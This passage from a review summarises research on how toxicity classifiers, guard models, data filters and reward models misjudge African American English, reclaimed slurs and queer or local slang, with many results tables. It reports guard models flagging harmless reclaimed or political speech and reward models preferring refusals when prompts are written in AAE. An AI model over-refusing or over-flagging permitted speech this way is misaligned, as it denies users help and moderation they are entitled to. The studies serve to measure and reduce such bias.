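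Halevy and colleagues trained word-based models and BERT, which reads subwords, on the same data, so their results allow a more direct comparison. The table gives false positive rates for a combination of four datasets. The first two models use logistic regression on words and word pairs. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that occur in few tweets.

| Model | Units | AAE | SAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
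| N-gram | Words and word pairs | 38.5% | 5.4% | 33.1 |
| TF-IDF | Words | 47.3% | 6.5% | 40.8 |
| GloVe | Words | 61.5% | 10.6% | 50.9 |
| BERT | Subwords | 30.0% | 4.6% | 25.4 |

The subword model had the smallest gap. If splitting were the main source of the bias, BERT should have done worse than the others.

The comparison has two weaknesses. BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text, which may have made up for any harm from splitting words. The test also included few harmless AAE tweets, probably a few dozen in the combined data. The Davidson dataset had about 13, and BERT and the n-gram model each wrongly flagged about four of them. BERT had the larger gap between AAE and SAE on this dataset because it made fewer mistakes on SAE.

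Word-based models can also cover a dialect poorly. Davidson and colleagues limited each classifier to 10,000 words and phrases, so rare spellings probably had no effect on its decisions. A GloVe model usually gives all unknown words the same vector. These studies show that a large gap can arise without subword splitting, but not that vocabulary coverage is irrelevant.

### Attempts to repair the classifiers

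Xia and colleagues tried to make a classifier ignore dialect through adversarial training. An encoder *H* turns a tweet *x* into a list of numbers, from which a classifier *C* predicts the toxicity label *y*. An adversary *D* tries to work out from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. After an initial round of ordinary training, they alternated between training the adversary and adjusting the encoder and classifier to minimize

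α · *L*(*C*(*H*(*x*)), *y*) + (1 − α) · *L*(*D*(*H*(*x*)), 0.5)

where *L* measures prediction error. The second term is lowest when the adversary can only guess and gives every tweet a 50% chance of being AAE. Xia and colleagues set α, the weight on predicting toxicity, to 0.05.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several debiasing methods using RoBERTa, a subword model related to BERT. One method trained RoBERTa alongside a second model that received only the dialect scores, so that RoBERTa would gain less from relying on dialect. Another kept only a third of the training tweets. It worked best when it kept the tweets that a model had found hardest to classify.

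They also tried to correct the labels by using GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labeled toxic, or 12%.

Halevy and colleagues instead combined two classifiers. If a general BERT model flagged a tweet and the dialect model scored it as AAE, a second BERT model made the final decision. This second model had extra training on unlabeled AAE tweets before learning from the labeled ones.

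| Repair | Training data | AAE false positives before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Adversarial training | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Training with a dialect-only model | Founta | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| Keeping the hardest third of tweets | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Relabeling | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Two classifiers | Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Two classifiers | Four datasets combined | 30.0% | 27.7% |

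The starting rates differ because the studies used different models and definitions of AAE, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

Adversarial training failed on the Davidson dataset, where 97% of AAE tweets in the test portion had a toxic label. Having so few harmless examples also makes the result too noisy to show whether the method made the bias worse. On both datasets, removing more of the dialect information eventually made toxicity detection much less accurate.

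Relabeling worked best in the comparison by Zhou, Sap and colleagues. It cut the false positive rate by about a quarter with the same model and tokenizer, which is good evidence that the labels cause part of the gap. It also narrowed the gap on tweets by users who reported their race. The share flagged fell from 12.6% to 10.6% for African American users and from 7.2% to 6.9% for white users. Keeping the hardest tweets barely changed that gap, although it lowered the false positive rate for AAE.

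The relabeling was only a demonstration. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. They warned against using the method in practice because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and might introduce toxic language.

The gains from using two classifiers are less certain. The Founta test had only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement from 22.9% to 18.3% amounts to less than one tweet. When Halevy and colleagues trained the system to detect only hate speech, the share of hateful AAE tweets it failed to flag rose from 52% to 80%, although some of those tweets may have had the wrong label.

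### Perspective and its replacements

The studies above mostly tested classifiers that researchers had built themselves, but many websites have used Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. In 2018, according to Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Every word in the first sentence is common, so unusual splitting by the tokenizer probably doesn't explain the difference.

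Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) compared Perspective with Detoxify, an open-source alternative, in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. In one example, Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detoxify scored them at 0.03 and 0.76, and a version of Detoxify designed to be less biased scored them at 0.02 and 0.53. Poor tokenization could explain these increases, but so could training data in which people disguise swear words with odd spellings. Resende and colleagues did not examine how the tools split the text.

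For a broader test, they counted expressions from a dictionary of AAE in tweets, subtitles of YouTube film reviews and transcribed interviews. They estimated how these expressions affected toxicity scores after controlling for swearing, grammar and other text features. Perspective scores rose with the number of AAE expressions in all three kinds of text. The pattern was less consistent for Detoxify, and its less biased version showed a significant effect in the subtitles and interviews but not in the tweets. YouTube generated the subtitles automatically, probably with mostly standard spellings, so the effect there more likely comes from word choice than from respelling.

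The count is a weak measure of dialect, however. Interviews with white speakers from Ohio averaged 480 of these expressions, more than the 434 in interviews with African American speakers. The dictionary evidently includes many words that other Americans also use.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, so its closure will make it harder for researchers to repeat earlier tests.

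Jigsaw did not name a replacement in its notice, but some platforms are moving to general language models. The forum software company Discourse has advised users of its Perspective plugin to switch to its AI tools, which can apply each community's own rules. Platforms can also use guard models. Both kinds of model usually process text as subwords, unlike the word-based classifiers in the early studies, so how a tokenizer splits dialect could directly affect their decisions.

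## Community slang and reclaimed slurs in moderation models

A moderation model can misclassify community language because it has not learned what a term means, or because it has learned the meaning but does not account for who is speaking. Better tokenizer coverage could help only with the first problem, since a reclaimed slur has the same tokens in affectionate and hostile uses.

### How guard models decide

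A guard model compares a text with a policy and returns a label or a probability. Some guard models receive the policy as part of the prompt, while others learned a fixed set of harm categories in training. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe four widely used moderation systems:

| System | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 hazard categories | "Safe" or "unsafe", plus a category |
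| ShieldGemma (Google) | Policy text in the prompt | Probability of a violation |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 13 types of harm, learned in training | Yes or no for a harmful request, a harmful response and a refusal |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Categories such as hate and harassment | A score for each category |

ShieldGemma is given the policy and the text, and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next token are converted into a probability that the text breaks the policy. Chance and Chang counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. Chu and colleagues used that token's probability as the harm score if it was "unsafe", and one minus the probability if it was "safe", so a text the model labels "safe" with a probability of 0.9 has a harm score of 0.1.

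These policies don't clearly forbid reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race, and affectionate use of a slur within the group it targets does neither. ShieldGemma's policy is more ambiguous because it lists racial slurs as a violation but allows positive references to a protected group.

### An audit of eight systems

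Chance and Chang used 300 social media posts to test the four systems, four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and Perspective, the scoring service that is about to close. A third of the posts contained the n-word, a third an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and a third a misogynistic slur (the "b-word"). At least five members of the targeted community had labeled each post, and a majority vote decided whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. About 59% were labeled reclaimed.

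The general models and Omni-Moderation answered the question directly, by labeling each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not, so Chance and Chang counted a flag from any of these three as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. They then measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

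Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A system that labeled every post reclaimed would agree with the annotators on 59% of posts, but its kappa would be 0 because *p*<sub>e</sub> would also be 0.59.

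Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. On the n-word, only Llama 3 did better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04. Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general ones. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more than 59% of the time, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to their prompts.

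WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so it classified only 37% of the posts correctly. However, its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, not social media posts. The result is a reason for caution if platforms reuse it for posts, but it provides little evidence about how well WildGuard does its intended job.

Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. It labeled almost all the flagged posts as hate, whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. Its written definition of hate would exclude most reclaimed uses, so the problem seems to be how the model applies the policy rather than the policy itself.

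The audit tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which all date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Chance and Chang also say Omni-Moderation returns scores, yet they report labels and written explanations from it, which makes its results hard to interpret.

### Disagreement among annotators

The posts come from a corpus that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues built for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities view reclaimed slurs. They collected about 12,000 posts and chose 100 for each slur, favoring posts that an automated classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. They recruited 21 annotators through three professional networks (Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML) and interviewed seven of the annotators.

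The annotators often disagreed. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two annotators and missing answers. They also asked each annotator two questions: whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. They compared the share of "yes" answers with Perspective's identity attack score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

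| Slur | Agreement on "reclaimed" (alpha) | Agreement on "derogatory" (alpha) | Average gap from Perspective, author in the group | Average gap from Perspective, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Annotators agreed no better than chance on whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed. This weakens the audit's finding that models do worst on the n-word, because different annotators might have produced a different majority vote, and no system could agree closely with such unstable labels. The audit's evidence that WildGuard flags nearly everything does not depend on these labels.

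Annotators sometimes disagreed because they lacked context. One post said that certain women wanted "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another considered nonsense. Some posts used the b-word for a dog or the f-word for cigarettes, as in British slang. Annotators also had different personal histories with the words. Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement is part of how communities use reclaimed slurs, not an error to remove.

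Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to what annotators wanted for authors outside the Black community than for Black authors, and none were below 0.40. In effect, it treated Black users as outsiders, although it had no information about who they were. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, apparently because it did not account for the British use of the f-slur to mean a cigarette. That mistake could be corrected without knowing the author's identity.

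### Adding a definition to the policy

Chance and Chang also tested whether better instructions would help. They added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, then measured how well it identified reclaimed posts using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of posts a system labels as reclaimed that really are, and recall, the share of all reclaimed posts that it finds. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But the new sentence lowered the average violation probability for derogatory uses (by 0.06) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13).

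A general drop in scores can raise F1 even if the model is no better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Suppose six reclaimed posts and four derogatory ones all score between 0.50 and 0.60, so the system flags all ten. If every score falls by 0.13, it flags none. For reclaimed posts, recall rises from 0 to 1, precision is 0.6, and F1 rises from 0 to 0.75. But the order of the scores has not changed, and the system now misses all four derogatory posts.

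Most posts in the audit were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post reclaimed would give an F1 of about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma achieved with the new sentence. Chance and Chang conclude that the sentence made ShieldGemma less sensitive without improving its judgment. This fits the scores for the n-word, which fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones, and for the b-word, which fell more for derogatory uses. The larger average drop for reclaimed posts must therefore come mostly from the f-word, so the sentence may have helped ShieldGemma distinguish the two uses of that slur.

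Chance and Chang added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt for the general models and Omni-Moderation, and told each model to assume that the author belonged to the group. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations also began to repeat words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and lost details specific to each slur.

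Chance and Chang did not try definitions with WildGuard or Llama Guard 3, which they consider impossible to steer this way. But Chu and colleagues included policy text in Llama Guard 3's prompt, so developers could at least test whether changing that text helps.

### Telling a model who is speaking

In an earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets by non-binary users and replaced the slurs in them with others from a list of eight. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, but 82.4% harmful if the author did not.

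Dorn and colleagues then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three older language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). When the language models were given only the text, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in their harm scores, compared with 5% or less for the annotators' scores. This suggests that the models reacted to the slurs as keywords.

In 464 of the texts, wording such as "us" suggested that the author belonged to the group. The language models still flagged many of these as harmful. Their best F1 for detecting harm was 0.24, but this understates their performance because the published results imply that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. The published precision and recall also imply that LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless texts, and that telling it the author belonged to the group made almost no difference. Adding four worked examples, each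 with an explanation, reduced the rate to about 15%. Giving GPT-3.5 the same information about the author had a larger effect, reducing its rate from about 60% to 35%.

A model may ignore who is speaking even when it has that information, though examples can partly correct this. On real platforms, the information is often missing. The organizers of MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, gave some teams users' profile biographies. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to detect signs that an author was part of the LGBTQ+ community and combined it with a slur classifier. The combined system's average F1 was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish. A simpler classifier scored 0.90 and 0.67, but neither difference was statistically significant.

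Biographies may still be useful, because the simpler classifier read them too. The Spanish data also had only 133 reclaimed examples, which gave the models little to learn from. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), another entry, lists scarce and unbalanced data among the main obstacles, along with differences in how each language's speakers reclaim slurs. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that guessing a person's sexuality or gender from a profile also raises privacy concerns.

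Another approach is to let users decide what to see. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that let users view replies with moderately high toxicity scores and decide whether to allow similar wording in future. In a pilot study with 27 volunteers recruited within Google DeepMind, users chose to allow it 68% of the time, and the filter triggered 2.4 times per conversation instead of 4.8. This approach doesn't require a better tokenizer or guesses about identity, but it is harder to apply to public posts because other people will read them and may want different limits.

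### Queer slang beyond slurs

Moderation models also flag slang that has never been a slur. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing more than 500 queer slang terms, mostly from Reddit and the rest from podcasts and film and television subtitles. Annotators judged all the sentences harmless, but a classifier used to filter the Dolma training corpus flagged 7.8% as toxic, and HateBERT, a hate speech classifier, flagged 31.2%.

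These false positive rates don't show how much of the problem comes from the slang, since HateBERT may also flag a lot of other informal text. The results for individual terms are more useful. Reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but drag slang such as "throw shade" and "drag family" could score just as high. These phrases are made of common English words, so poor tokenizer coverage is an unlikely cause. Veloso and colleagues suggest that the classifiers sometimes know only a word's conventional meaning. One of their examples is an adjective that derives from a misogynistic slur but means "amazing" in queer slang.

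The study also measured how well small language models predicted the sentences. Slang from African American and Latine communities was harder to predict than other queer slang, regardless of which of 25 datasets the models were trained on. This could be because the slang is scarce in training text or because tokenizers split it into smaller pieces, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

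Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested larger and more recent models. They collected 1,024 sentences containing queer slang from Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary, and asked four models to define the terms. For two of the models, they checked 50 definitions by hand in each of two conditions.

| Model | Correct, given only the term | Correct, given an example sentence and told that the term is queer slang |
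|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 90% |

The remaining 10% of Llama 4 Scout's definitions in the second condition were partly correct. Without context, the models often gave the everyday meaning of words such as "bear", which tokenizers probably keep whole. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" without a sentence for context, but both worked out its meaning when given one. Almost any tokenizer would split such a rare word, so splitting did not stop the models from understanding it.

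Large models therefore seem able to define most of this slang, at least when given some context. But defining a term is easier than moderating its use, and Denitto and Savoldi had removed harmful and vulgar sentences from their test. Some definitions also left out that a term was reclaimed or could be harmful when outsiders used it. A model that lacks this information could misclassify a speaker's use of the word even if it defines the word correctly.

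### Guard models adapted to local language

Developers can also train a guard model on the language of a particular place. Chu and colleagues created TWGuard by training Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts. They tested both models on 665 other prompts, 20% of which were harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 for harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 56.4% | 2.6% | 0.676 |
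| TWGuard | 94.0% | 0.2% | 0.965 |

Llama Guard 3 missed 58 harmful prompts. About 69% of these imitated a style of gossip question common on Taiwanese forums, in which a hostile remark is phrased as a casual question. One prompt contained a sexual term from Taiwanese Hokkien, written with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. A tokenizer might split that term badly, but the gossip questions are mainly a problem of interpretation.

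Qwen3Guard, a Chinese guard model, flagged 21 harmless prompts in its stricter setting, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. These mistakes probably come from a different policy on political speech rather than from unfamiliar words.

TWGuard's low false positive rate may not hold for harmless slang that looks toxic. It wrongly flagged only one of about 532 harmless test prompts, but those prompts came from texts that had already received low toxicity scores. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training data. On ToxicChat, a separate benchmark of real conversations, TWGuard's F1 was 0.645, compared with 0.538 for Llama Guard 3, so local training does not seem to have harmed its general performance.

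Catching harm also trades off against avoiding false positives. A version trained on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts caught 97.7% of the harmful ones but flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones, about nine times TWGuard's rate.

Singapore's government uses a locally adapted classifier called *LionGuard 2*. An OpenAI model first converts each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier then scores those numbers for six types of harm. Its developers compared it with other systems on RabakBench, a Singaporean moderation benchmark. These are the F1 scores for harmful texts in Singlish:

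| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.881 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.696 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.640 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.606 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.552 |
| Llama Guard 3 after training on Singlish | 0.898 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to tokenization. Llama Guard 3 went from the lowest score in the table to the highest after further training, which normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged. More local examples could therefore fix most of its original difficulty with Singlish. The developers' own classifier had an average F1 of 0.803 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 0.453 when trained only on public English datasets.

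The benchmark probably favors LionGuard 2, because both use the same categories of harm, but the differences are large. LionGuard 2 was also less affected by random misspellings and changes of capitalization and punctuation, which would alter how a tokenizer splits the text. Its F1 fell by 0.015, while OpenAI Moderation's fell by 0.118.

Local adaptation has drawbacks. LionGuard 2 depends on a closed OpenAI model, so its developers may have to retrain and retest it whenever OpenAI changes that model. Its F1 on a general English benchmark from OpenAI was 0.705, compared with 0.822 for Llama Guard 3. It also did much worse in Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages, with an F1 of 0.666 on RabakBench. Adding machine-translated Tamil to the training data made the results worse. The developers plan to look for better Tamil examples and explore separate tokenization methods for the language.

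## How data filters, reward models and safety tuning treat dialect

A chatbot's developers first collect and filter text for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. They then tune the model, often with a reward model, to give helpful answers and decline harmful requests. The cause of a wrongful refusal could arise as early as the filtering of web text.

### African American English in pretraining data

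*Data Caricatures* estimates how much AAE is in large text collections. It applies Blodgett and colleagues' Twitter-based dialect model to each document and counts the documents for which AAE is the most likely category.

| Collection | Documents classified as AAE |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 before its block list | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

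FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational pages and serves as a baseline. The other collections range from 0.007% to 0.18%.

The true shares are probably lower. Three AAE speakers trained in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 documents the dialect model had selected. They found AAE features in 45% of the documents scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those scoring above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names such as Lil Wayne. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a web page is in AAE.

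Much of the AAE that remains is also unlike the way people write to a chatbot. About 12% of the documents classified as AAE in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were company posts that imitated AAE to advertise products.

C4's block list removed 37% of the documents classified as African American English (AAE), compared with about 8% of all documents. Omitting "is" or "are" was the most common AAE feature before the filtering and much rarer afterward.

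Newer filters use statistical models instead of word lists. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English (AAE) than text associated with white Americans. This comparison used pages with dialect scores of at least 0.8, so many of the "AAE" pages may have been lists of names that a good filter should remove. In a second test, on texts from known sources, most filters favored transcripts of AAE conversations over tweets and lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. The paper concludes that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

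### Disagreement between filters and guard models

Filters and guard models also often flag different text as harmful. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most of these collections. The filters were a block list of slurs, a block list of sexual terms, HateBERT and the Dolma toxicity classifier. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was low for most pairs.

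| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 | 0.30 |
| Sexual-term block list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Sexual-term block list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Sexual-term block list and Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with a list of sexual words than with Llama Guard 3, partly because their policies differ. Of the sentences that Llama Guard 3 flagged and no filter did, 69% were flagged for intellectual property or privacy, and none of the filters checks for either.

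Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not false positive rates for ordinary text. The students also weighed the harm of removing each text against the harm of keeping it, rather than judging whether it broke a policy. They agreed moderately with each other (kappa = 0.46).

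Among sentences in the audit that at least one filter flagged, Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of those mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. The audit selected sentences that mention gender or regional origin, so it does not test dialect. Still, if these systems disagree so much on ordinary web text, a dialect gap in one may not appear in another.

### Detoxified models

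A biased toxicity classifier can distort both a model's training and the test of whether the training worked. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and others on versions of C4 they had filtered by Perspective score. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents.

The models received tweets as prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. The automatic measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that had a Perspective score above 0.5. Human raters also scored 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

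| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Automatic | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest filter | Automatic | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered | Human | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | Human | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Filtering reduced toxicity for both dialects on the automatic measure, but AAE prompts went from 1.2 to about 1.6 times as likely as the other dialect's prompts to produce a toxic continuation. Human raters found similar levels for the two dialects, though their samples were too small to rule out a modest difference (the standard errors for the filtered model were 0.03 and 0.04). The measures also differ because the automatic one depends on the worst of 25 continuations and the human one is an average. Still, Perspective's known bias against AAE probably explains at least part of the remaining gap on the automatic measure.

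Filtering also raised the model's prediction error more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, and the error on AAE was already higher before filtering (5.53 compared with 4.77). A developer who relied on the automatic score might therefore respond to the gap by filtering more, which would make the model even worse at predicting AAE.

### How well pretrained models predict AAE

The tweets in that comparison differed in topic as well as dialect. Yang used about 1,200 reasoning problems, each in an SAE version and an AAE version with the same meaning, and measured the loss of nine pretrained models on both. The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and had not yet had any tuning. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss is

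loss = −(1/*n*) · Σ ln *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the model gave to token *t*<sub>i</sub> after reading the tokens before it. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A loss of 0 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and each additional nat means that the typical probability was lower by a factor of about 2.72.

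All nine models had higher loss on AAE than on SAE, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats (0.56 on average). At the average gap, the typical token in an AAE problem gets about 57% of the probability of a token in the SAE version.

Finer splitting alone would not produce this gap, since the easily predicted later tokens of a split word tend to lower the average. But memorization could explain part of it, because the SAE problems come from public benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, which the models may have seen in training. Yang renamed the functions in the programming problems to reduce this effect, but the other problems had no such protection.

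Yang also compared the gradients that the two versions produce. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss on a text. Training uses gradients to update the model, so two texts that teach it the same thing should have gradients that point in similar directions. Yang compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

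| Text compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A different SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with random characters inserted at a 5% rate | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capital letters | 0.34 |
| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

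The same problem written in AAE and in SAE produced less similar gradients than two unrelated SAE problems did. This was also true of an SAE problem and a copy with typing errors, so the effect is not specific to AAE, and the measure seems to respond more to a text's form than to its meaning. Still, rewriting a problem in AAE changed the gradient about as much as deleting 15% of its characters, even though AAE speakers can read the rewritten version without difficulty.

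Yang interprets the gradients as a sign that AAE is harder for models to learn from, but the experiment does not establish this because Yang trained no models. It shows how nine finished models would change after one more training step on each text. A model trained on little AAE will have a high loss on it and will probably need different updates, which might mean only that it still has more to learn from AAE. To test whether AAE is harder to learn, researchers would have to train models on varying amounts of it and compare their progress. The results also do not separate the effects of scarce data and poor tokenization. Yang examined tokenization in another experiment by splitting the problems into characters.

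### Reward models

Reward models, whose scores guide a chatbot's tuning, also seem to handle AAE less well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They converted the prompts and responses to AAE using ten grammatical rules and ten that respell words to match their pronunciation. All 17 models chose the better response less often after the conversion, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

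Some of the errors concerned safety. One model scored a refusal higher than a reply containing a PIN when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the reply with the PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" For a question about where to euthanize a sick dog, another model favored a supportive answer when the responses were in SAE and a refusal when they were in AAE. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common each error is, but they suggest that dialect can shift a reward model toward too little caution or too much.

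Mire and colleagues also compared SAE and AAE versions of the same reply to the same prompt. All 17 models scored the SAE reply higher, even when the prompt was in AAE. For AAE prompts, the difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Tuning with such scores would push a chatbot to answer AAE speakers in SAE. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot less trustworthy than an SAE one.

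Awkward conversions may have exaggerated the preference. In an earlier validation of the respelling rules, AAE speakers rated the naturalness of converted texts at only 3.01 out of 5. Mire and colleagues therefore ran another test with 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets and their SAE versions. Six models gave significantly higher scores to SAE, nine to AAE, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited because a tweet without a prompt is very different from a chatbot's reply.

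Yang's results look less like a preference for SAE. Yang gave ten reward models a reasoning problem in SAE or AAE, followed by the same correct answer, then subtracted the AAE score from the SAE score.

| Type of problem | Average difference | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | SAE |
| Math | +0.04 | Not significant |
| Logic | −0.08 | AAE |
| Planning | −0.14 | AAE |

The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. They also varied between closely related models. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favored SAE by 0.41, while one built on the tuned version favored AAE by 0.19.

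In another test, Yang asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had the reward models score single tokens as answers. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens found only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This rules out a simple penalty on every token associated with a dialect. But "Calculate" is a strange answer to the question in any dialect, so the test is weak evidence that reward models favor AAE words.

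The two studies are compatible because they changed different parts of the conversation. When Mire and colleagues compared replies, they changed the dialect of the reply, while Yang changed only the dialect of the problem. A reward model can favor SAE in a chatbot's replies, where it has mostly seen SAE, without consistently favoring it in users' questions. The mixed results on human-written pairs also fit Yang's finding that the preference depends on the text.

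A reward model can also be less accurate in one dialect without scoring either one higher on average. Suppose it gives the better response a score of 2.0 and the worse one 1.6 in SAE, but 1.7 and 1.9 in AAE. The average is 1.8 in both dialects, but the model ranks the AAE responses in the wrong order.

In tuning, how a reward model ranks responses usually matters more than their average score. Common methods compare several responses to the same prompt, so an equal penalty on every response to an AAE prompt largely cancels out. Wrong rankings and a preference for SAE replies do not cancel out, so the results of Mire and colleagues are a better guide to what a chatbot would learn, although their converted text may overstate the problem.

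### Why safety tuning may transfer unevenly

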